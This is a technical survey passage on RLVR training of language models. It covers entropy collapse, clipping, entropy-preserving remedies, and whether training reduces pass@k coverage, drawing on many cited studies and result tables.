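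Jin and colleagues also found that the correlation between entropy and accuracy changed from task to task. For the Qwen model, the rank correlation was +0.42 on AIME 2024, +0.05 on AIME 2025, +0.63 on the instruction-following test IF-Eval and −0.89 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. With a Llama model, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83. The Llama values look as though they rest on only six data points, so the reversal may not be reliable. Even so, there is no sign of a general exchange rate between entropy and accuracy. (Entropy tracked confidence more consistently, and the runs with the lowest entropy were the most overconfident.)

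### What the covariance explains

Jin and colleagues checked the second step of the covariance account by recording the covariance between log-probability and advantage during five kinds of training run. The rank correlation between this covariance and the change in entropy was generally small, whereas Cui and colleagues had reported that the two quantities "matched exactly".

Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes the discrepancy. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. With AdamW, a token's logit no longer rises in proportion to its advantage. Noise may also contribute, because both quantities fluctuated a lot during training.

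Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, got a very different result. They compared neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs and predicted the direction of the entropy change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in its size. However, they used the covariance between log-probability and the *actual change in the logits*, whereas Jin and colleagues used the advantage instead of the logit change.

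The two results are therefore compatible. The formula with Δz is a calculus approximation that holds for any small change in the logits, whatever caused it. Yu and colleagues showed that the changes between checkpoints were small enough for the approximation to work. They did not show that advantages produced those changes, and Jin and colleagues' measurements cast doubt on whether they did. Yu and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and leave causal tests to later work.

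An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that the simplified theory can still predict the direction of entropy changes under AdamW. They copied a model and its optimizer state after one update, then applied a second update to each copy, varying only the clipping settings. Clipping at the lower bound raised entropy and clipping at the upper bound lowered it, as predicted.

### Why clipping at the top lowers entropy

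GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. At typical settings, clipping takes effect once the probability of a token with a positive advantage rises above 1.2 times what it was when the model produced the batch, or the probability of a token with a negative advantage falls below 0.8 times what it was then.

The upper clipping bound, 1.2 times a token's previous probability, restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the bound, so the bound never limits it, but a token at 1% hits the bound at 1.2%. Clipping therefore often cancels updates that would have made a rare but successful token more likely, which leaves entropy lower than it would have been. Clip-Higher raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token at 1% can reach 1.28% before clipping starts.

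The lower bound has the opposite effect. A token at 99% would have to fall to 79.2% within one batch to reach it, while a rare token can easily lose a fifth of its small probability. Clipping at the lower bound therefore protects rare tokens from further decreases and helps keep entropy up.

Clip-Higher preserves entropy by raising the upper clipping bound, so that less clipping happens there. This is consistent with the title of Park and colleagues' paper, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy*, because "clip-high" refers to the act of clipping at the upper bound.

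Park and colleagues' proof assumes that one token holds nearly all the probability at a position. In one run with a small Qwen model, the share of positions where one token had at least 99% of the probability rose from 63% to 86% in 360 steps, so training made the assumption more accurate. In a model with randomly initialized weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly, clipping under random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

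Clipping explains only part of the fall in entropy. With one update per batch, the current and old probabilities are the same, so clipping has no effect. In such a run by Jin and colleagues, entropy still ended at 0.118, about a third of its starting value. With four updates per batch, it ended at 0.018 with clipping and 0.067 without. Less varied training problems also lowered entropy. A run on 616 similar problems with one update per batch ended at 0.024, yet it scored 45.1% on mathematics, slightly more than the 44.1% from training on the full set of about 17,000.

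### Remedies and their scores

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds α*H* to the objective, but α is hard to choose. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a value of 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy keep rising late in training. Verma concluded from two failed runs that no constant bonus is stable, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. Jin and colleagues' adaptive version largely solves this problem by adjusting α during training.

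*Long-MDR* (2026) instead waits until entropy has collapsed, then resumes training from a saved checkpoint with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. The argument for waiting is that the model explores plenty early on, and a bonus then would interfere with learning from its first successes. The paper trains research agents that use tools over more than 75 turns, where an early choice can decide which sources the agent ever sees.

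Cui and colleagues found that neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty towards the reference model worked well, and they developed two methods that act on very few tokens. Each token's contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage is the product of how far each quantity is above its batch average. A small fraction of tokens contributes a disproportionate share.

Clip-Cov randomly selects some of these tokens and removes their gradients from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the original paper's settings, under which Clip-Cov selects two of every 10,000 tokens, choosing only from those whose contribution is between 1 and 5. KL-Cov ranks the tokens and applies a KL penalty to the highest-ranked ones, which discourages the update from changing their probabilities much. *HEALing Entropy Collapse*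 (2026) applies this penalty to the same proportion, two tokens in 10,000.

Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks appear in verl's *Recipe* (2025), Cui and colleagues' own page in the documentation of the training library verl:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

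The published averages differ from the simple means of the seven scores, which would put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model (41.7 to 41.1), so the ranking of the two methods there is uncertain. Both beat GRPO by either average. The gains were much larger for the 32-billion-parameter model, where KL-Cov raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 36.8%. Late in training, KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the baseline's.

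Jin and colleagues based their own remedy on which tokens cause the collapse. The model mostly samples tokens that are already probable, so positive advantages mostly make those tokens more probable. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Neither extreme gave the best accuracy, so they gave positive advantages a variable weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls by 0.05 whenever entropy is below a target of 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise.

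They compared the remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. The last column is the average score on LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval, which the models were not trained for.

| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics | Code and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 21.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 18.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 18.6% |
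| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 19.2% |
| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9% | 19.8% |
| Entropy added to advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 19.4% |

All these methods except the one that adds entropy to the advantage control entropy to some degree, but they hardly change average accuracy on mathematics. Final entropy varies by a factor of about 30, while the mathematics scores stay within 2.2 points of each other. Ordinary GRPO did best on code and instructions, with almost no entropy left. Cui and colleagues reported that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov outperformed GRPO, but that advantage does not appear here. It may depend on the model, since their largest gains came from a model more than four times as large.

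"Random clipping" is a control for Clip-Cov that removes the same proportion of gradients, but from randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. It raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058, while Clip-Cov raised it to 0.209. Choosing tokens by covariance rather than at random therefore increased entropy, but it made no difference to accuracy. The entropy result supports Cui and colleagues' account more than the weak correlations do.

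The effects of Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov vary between runs. Clip-Higher only delayed the entropy collapse in Verma's search agent, but it raised entropy above the starting level in Jin and colleagues' run. Verma's best version used Clip-Cov, although two evaluations of it gave different scores, 30.8% and 23.1%, and the difference remains unexplained. A 7-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues trained with Clip-Cov broke down. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the share of its responses with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.2%. By then nearly every rollout failed, so most groups had no advantages to learn from, and Clip-Cov had no high-covariance tokens to act on.

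### Which uncertainty the training removes

Average entropy treats uncertainty about a wrong turn and a choice between two good methods as the same thing. Yu and colleagues separate them with what they call reward-conditioned entropy allocation. For whole responses *Y* to a prompt, with reward *R* equal to 1 or 0 and success probability *p*, the entropy splits exactly into

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid R=1) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid R=0)$$

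The first term is uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. The second is variety among correct responses and the third is variety among wrong ones. Suppose a policy starts with 50% accuracy, two equally likely correct responses and eight equally likely wrong ones:

| Policy | Accuracy | Correct responses it gives | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50% | 2 | 2.08 |
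| After losing most errors | 95% | 2 | 0.96 |
| After losing a correct response | 50% | 1 | 1.73 |

The second policy has lost more than half its entropy without losing anything useful. The third has much more entropy than the second, but most of it comes from the variety of its mistakes.

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with each of six algorithms. In all 12 trained models, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones. This might be because wrong responses come from harder problems, so the researchers repeated the comparison on problems where each model had produced at least eight responses of both kinds. The difference remained in all 12 models and was statistically clear in ten. A method that keeps average entropy high may therefore preserve a good deal of uncertainty in wrong responses.

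They also had a model group correct responses by solution strategy, and people audited the groupings. They measured the effective number of strategies as $e^H$, where *H* is the entropy over strategies, so two equally common strategies count as 2 and a 99–1 split counts as about 1.06. Every trained model for which they could report a figure lost some variety, but the losses were modest. The 3-billion-parameter models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number of strategies, and the 7-billion-parameter models between 85.9% and 96.2%.

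Accuracy sometimes improved despite low entropy. With GTPO, a variant of GRPO, entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet by the end MATH-500 accuracy had risen from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one. At the smaller size, the Clip-Cov run finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy of the six algorithms. Near-zero entropy also had drawbacks, since GTPO kept the fewest strategies at both sizes and its pass@64 fell. Yu and colleagues used one random seed and one model family, so the small differences between algorithms are unreliable. The GTPO result is less likely to be noise because it appeared at both sizes.

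High entropy does not guarantee useful exploration. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a study of agents with 8 billion parameters, the run with the second-highest final entropy solved 22 tasks, while a run with lower final entropy solved 24. A difference of two tasks is weak evidence, but the extra entropy brought no obvious benefit.

Yeo and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing against Cheng and colleagues' method, listed in Jin and colleagues' table as "entropy added to advantage". The method adds a multiple of each token's entropy to its advantage, capped at half the advantage's size. This reinforces uncertain tokens more strongly in correct responses and penalizes them less in wrong ones, whereas an entropy bonus directly rewards the model for being uncertain. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training with this method ended with even less entropy than GRPO, but in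 Yeo and colleagues' experiments it ended with the most entropy of any method they tried. The same formula can apparently raise or lower entropy, depending on the model and the rest of the training setup.

Yeo and colleagues' method keeps the average advantage of each response unchanged but redistributes it among the tokens. In a correct response, uncertain tokens get more of the credit. In a wrong response, confident tokens get more of the blame, which leaves the model freer to continue differently from the uncertain ones next time. On Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 72.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for Cheng and colleagues' method, and it ended with lower entropy.

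The direction of the redistribution made a larger difference on the base version of that model:

| Tokens with most credit in correct responses | Tokens with most blame in wrong responses | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain | Confident | 31.0% |
| All equal | All equal | 24.5% |
| Confident | Uncertain | 22.6% |

On problems that this base model rarely solved, the method also produced more varied final answers than GRPO. Two randomly chosen responses gave the same answer 10.1% of the time, compared with 16.6% for GRPO.

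## Whether trained models solve fewer problems given many attempts

A narrower range of answers matters most if the model can no longer solve problems that it used to solve. Yue and colleagues tested for this by giving base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. From this and further tests, Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR reduces coverage and gives a model no reasoning ability that the base model lacked.

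A trained model can solve fewer problems than its base model given many attempts and still solve some that the base model did not. Suppose the base model solves 80 of 100 problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solves 75. The trained model may have lost five problems and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 15. Coverage falls by five points in both cases, but only in the second does the trained model solve problems that the base model did not. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare the lists of solved problems.

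### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only for correctness. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompts and sampling settings on six benchmarks, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

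The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with particularly strong AIME scores, led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but the base models eventually overtook them too.

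The curves also crossed on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures. Those tests compared models already fine-tuned to follow instructions with the same models after RLVR.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the trained model missed four that the base model had solved and gained one that it had not. With so few problems, luck could explain some of the changes. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 36% chance of failing it 1,024 times in a row.

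### How training length and entropy affect the loss

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH. They tested the model on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
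| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points and coverage fell by 4.4. Three of the other five algorithms tested (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished with slightly more coverage than the base model on both test sets. The loss of coverage is therefore less universal than it appears from the crossing curves, and it depends a good deal on when training stops.

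Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The equations for equally rewarded solutions don't explain this drop. A penalty that weak should make little difference either way, so the result may be specific to this run. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the trained model still ended up below the base model.

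Low entropy could explain the loss of coverage if the trained model still had all its solutions but sampled too narrowly to reach them. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities at every position. On the AMC23 competition problems, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at the usual temperature of 0.6. Raising the temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47, matching the base model's. Coverage improved a little but remained below the base model's.

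An example shows why raising the temperature can't undo the training. Suppose an unusual first step has a probability of 5% in the base model and 0.01% in the trained model, and one common step takes all the rest. At a temperature of 0.6, the base model takes the unusual step 0.7% of the time. Even at a higher temperature of 0.9, the trained model takes it 0.004% of the time. In 256 attempts, the base model has an 85% chance of trying the step at least once, and the trained model has a 1% chance. The trained model can still match the base model's average entropy, because the higher temperature adds randomness at many other positions where it doesn't help.

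### Whether the base model already had the solutions

To support their second conclusion, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's responses. They used perplexity,

$$(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the response and $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gives to token *t*. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean worse prediction. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most predictable responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning.

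This evidence is weak because it comes from only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model per problem. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can miss a rare but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of one in a million under the base model, it raises the perplexity by only 1.4% compared with a token of probability 1, even though the base model would need about a million tries to take that step.

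In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen mathematics model, always picking the most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved 23.5% of them with one attempt, 91% with 16, and all 29 with 64. For these problems, training made existing solutions more probable. However, GSM8K is easy enough that a base model can solve nearly all of it in a few tries, so this test had little chance of revealing a new ability.

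Du and colleagues also looked at what changed inside another small Qwen model during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. The features that grew stronger mostly corresponded to arithmetic operators, mathematical typesetting and breaks between steps. When they artificially strengthened these features in the base model, its accuracy under strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%. The trained model scored 17.5%.

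Most of that improvement came from formatting answers so that the scoring program could find them, since accuracy with the format ignored changed much less. But when Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps, accuracy without the format requirement rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer run also improved the answers themselves. They did not test whether the base model could also have produced the additional correct answers.

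Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model by a wide margin at every number of attempts, so training can raise the whole pass@k curve. The comparison leaves open whether RLVR can produce new reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 itself went through RLVR before it wrote those solutions.

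### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model with a thousand attempts can also be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such successes inflate the base model's coverage. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its answer and its reasoning are both correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer.)

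The formula is otherwise the standard estimate of pass@k. If *D* of *G* responses have a correct answer and sound reasoning, then

$$\mathrm{CoT\text{-}Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

If 4 of 1,024 responses have the right answer but only one of them contains correct reasoning, the ordinary pass@256 is 68%. The stricter version, which counts only the response with correct reasoning, is 25%.

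Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with the DAPO system. They used another language model, with 8 billion parameters, to check the reasoning in each response several times. They reported results for counting the reasoning as correct if at least one check, a majority, or all of them approved it. When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up with the trained one as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

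Training made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could already produce sound solutions within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems were mathematical and had whole-number answers.

How much accidental success matters also depends on whose checks one trusts. Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME 2024 problems that a model could sometimes get right without any reasoning, and the curves changed little. They then read the correct responses to the hardest remaining problems that each model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model had one for four of six. The base model also overtook the trained one in programming,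 where solutions must pass a set of tests and lucky guesses are very unlikely.

The automatic judge could check far more responses than people could read, and Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. But the judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. If it tended to mark brief solutions as incomplete, the base model could lose credit for valid solutions, and running the same judge several times would not remove that bias.

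Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let α and β be the probabilities of a right answer after sound and unsound reasoning, $p_c$ the share of responses with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of rollouts, the average advantages are

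$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

for sound and unsound reasoning. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and $p_c$ = 0.2, they are +1.46 and −0.36. The reward thus improves the reasoning even though it depends only on the answer. But the theorem treats all sound reasoning as one category. The total probability of sound solutions can rise while the rarer ones disappear, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of coverage.

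### Problems gained and problems lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted gains and losses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the scores were:

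| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs raised accuracy by almost 11 points and lowered coverage by 4.5 points. The next 15 epochs lowered coverage by another 4.6 points and raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16% at the start.

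To see which problems changed hands, Chen and colleagues drew 256 responses per problem before and after training on Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The base model had failed to solve 265 problems and had solved 711. After 20 epochs, the trained model solved 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711. (These counts put the base model's coverage at 73%, while the benchmark scores in the same paper imply about 78%. The two analyses may have scored answers differently.)

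Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR does teach models to solve new problems, but that larger losses hide the gains. The losses are well supported. They were four times as common as gains, whereas the two would be about equally common if training had changed nothing and both came from luck in sampling. In 32 of the 152 lost problems, the base model had been right at least five times. Without any effect from training, there is only a 3% chance that five successes across two equal sets of 256 responses would all fall in the base model's set.

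The evidence for gains is thinner. Of the 38 gained problems, 21 had only one correct response out of 256, and three had five or more. There were more gains earlier in training, when the model solved 70 of the 265 problems after two epochs. Chen and colleagues also point out that 68 problems were solved at two or more checkpoints in a row, which is unlikely to be luck in the later samples. But the base model's failures could still be bad luck. If it solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it will fail 256 times in a row 28% of the time. A trained model with the same 0.5% chance would then solve the problem at most of the later checkpoints without any improvement. Drawing another 256 responses from the base model would help determine whether the gains are real.

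### One success in eight

Chen and colleagues explain the losses with a calculation. If a problem produces one correct rollout out of eight, the natural estimate of the model's success probability is 1/8. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is then

$$1-\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1-1.43\times10^{-15}$$

Coverage at 256 attempts has almost no room to improve on a problem that the model already solves with probability 1/8. The slope of pass@k with respect to the success probability *p* is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For *k* = 256, the slope is 256 when *p* is zero and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when *p* is 1/8. Further updates on the problem can improve pass@1 but not coverage, and they keep concentrating probability on the solutions that the model already favours. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining with respect to pass@256.

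The estimate of 1/8 is very rough. A problem with a success probability of 0.5% produces exactly one correct rollout in eight about 4% of the time, and its true pass@256 is only 72%. A group with no successes is also ambiguous, because a problem that the model solves within 256 attempts 99% of the time still produces eight failures in 87% of groups. The calculation is a good guide to where coverage can improve on average, but not to which problems are out of reach.

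To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained models only on problems with a particular number of successful rollouts. Training only on problems with zero successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drops grew with the number of successes.

Under GRPO, training on problems with zero successes would do nothing, because every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. Training included no correct solutions to these problems, but it lowered the probability of the sampled wrong responses, which left more probability for all other responses, including correct ones.

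The result is harder to interpret because problems with zero successes supplied only negative updates and problems with eight successes supplied only positive ones. Coverage may have fallen because the model kept training on solved problems, because positive updates concentrate probability wherever they are used, or for both reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Either explanation would favour fewer updates on problems the model has mastered.

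Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. For each number of successes in a group of rollouts, it estimates how much an increase in *p* would improve pass@k, averaged over the values of *p* that could have produced that number. With eight rollouts and *k* set to 16, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0. The weight falls to 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three, and the method skips problems with four or more. The table compares it with the existing method it builds on, which gives correct responses 30% of their usual weight. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

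| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Existing method, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Existing method, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

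On the first three benchmarks, the new method kept the base model's coverage and most of the gain in accuracy. It did not clearly extend coverage, since the differences from the base model are at most 0.4 points. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems. Stopping the existing method after five epochs also recovered much of the lost coverage. All these numbers come from single training runs of one model, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

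### Adding worked solutions

Researchers can train a model on correct solutions to problems it never solves itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds. In each round, they sampled the model up to 256 times per training problem to find problems it could barely solve or could not solve at all. They picked ten of each, trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, and then ran GRPO on a larger set of problems of suitable difficulty.

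The method was tested on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. It raised pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and the trained model solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell to 350, which implies that in about 38 cases the trained model failed a problem that the starting model had solved.

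These results show that training that includes GRPO can increase coverage, but not that outcome rewards alone can. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, much as in distillation. Some of the starting scores also look too low. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts before training, yet Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge AIME solutions. A limit on response length or a strict answer format could explain the low score, and part of the gain might then come from learning to finish within the limit or format the answer correctly.

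Ordinary RLVR, which uses no teacher, can reduce coverage in one model and increase it in another, and these large differences are also not visible in the average. Pass@256 on MATH-500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for the Llama model and rose from 91.7% to 96.4% for Qwen3-8B.

### Models that use tools

Coverage may also behave differently when a model can look things up. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to *T* rounds of interaction with a tool. *T* matters because some questions can't be answered in one search. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to find out who the director is, so repeating the first search many times can't replace a second search that uses its result.

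Zhai and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding correct final answers. They trained a second copy to imitate expert searches for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could use up to five rounds of search on the two kinds of question but had no tool for MATH-500, which was not in the training data.

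| Problems | Before training | Imitation | GRPO | Gained and lost with GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the GRPO model solved 33.5% with one attempt, compared with 36.3% for the starting model. It overtook the starting model at around four attempts, and its lead grew to four percentage points at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse crossing. The GRPO model also varied its searches slightly more, averaging 45.5 distinct search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 before training. Imitation reduced the average to 14.7.

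The gain is small, however. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five gains and one loss would occur 22% of the time. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because the GRPO model solved nine dependent searches that the imitating model did not, while the reverse happened only once.

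Zhai and colleagues describe the gained questions as ones that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts, but they tested only 64. They attribute the gains to GRPO shifting probability towards search strategies that the starting model already used and that led to correct answers more often. If so, the starting model could solve these questions, but too rarely for a correct answer to appear in 64 attempts. RLVR can therefore increase coverage at a realistic number of attempts without creating a new strategy, just as it can reduce coverage without entirely removing one.

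### Proofs of open problems

If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, it is not limited to arguments people have already written down. Such a proof would rule out one reading of the claim that a trained model can do only what its base model can do.

But Yue and colleagues made a narrower claim, because they compared trained models with the base models they were trained from, at up to 1,024 attempts. A similar test of the system would require its base model, many attempts at the same theorem, and a record of what each later stage of training added.

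Without these, the proof would show only what the whole system can do. Rewards for reasoning steps, imitation of other models or extensive search could have contributed as much as outcome rewards.

A system could find a proof that its base model would practically never produce and still have lost the ability to solve other problems. Such losses could be a serious problem in research mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out one valid proof from thousands of failed attempts, so solving a problem on any attempt matters much more than solving it on the first.

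## How lost variety spreads to unsolved problems, and rewards for exploring

Comparing a base model with a finished model can show that coverage has fallen, but not how it fell. Song and colleagues looked for the loss during training. In each epoch, RLVR draws *n* rollouts for every training problem, so over *T* epochs the changing policy makes *nT* attempts at each problem. The researchers compared these with *nT* attempts by the unchanged base model.

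### Training compared with plain sampling

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH (the easy set) and 3,840 problems from DAPO's training data (the medium set). They kept running counts of the problems with at least one correct rollout and of the distinct final answers each problem had received. Mathematically equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, counted as one.

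At first, training solved problems faster than plain sampling, but it then slowed down and by the end had solved fewer problems than the base model did in the same number of attempts.

If training on one problem had no effect on the others, the two counts would be equal on average. A problem produces no reward gradient until it has its first correct rollout, and the KL penalty only pulls the policy back towards the base model. The policy would therefore answer each problem exactly as the base model does until its first success, and the counts include only first successes. Both the early lead and the later deficit must come from updates on other problems.

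Training also produced fewer distinct answers per problem than the base model, even on problems it had not yet solved. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation, because as the model learns to concentrate on one answer to the problems it solves, it also becomes more repetitive on the others. The comparison is imperfect because training and sampling from the base model leave different problems unsolved. Once training has fallen behind in the number of problems solved, its unsolved problems include some easier ones, where answers may be less varied anyway. The count of solved problems doesn't have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

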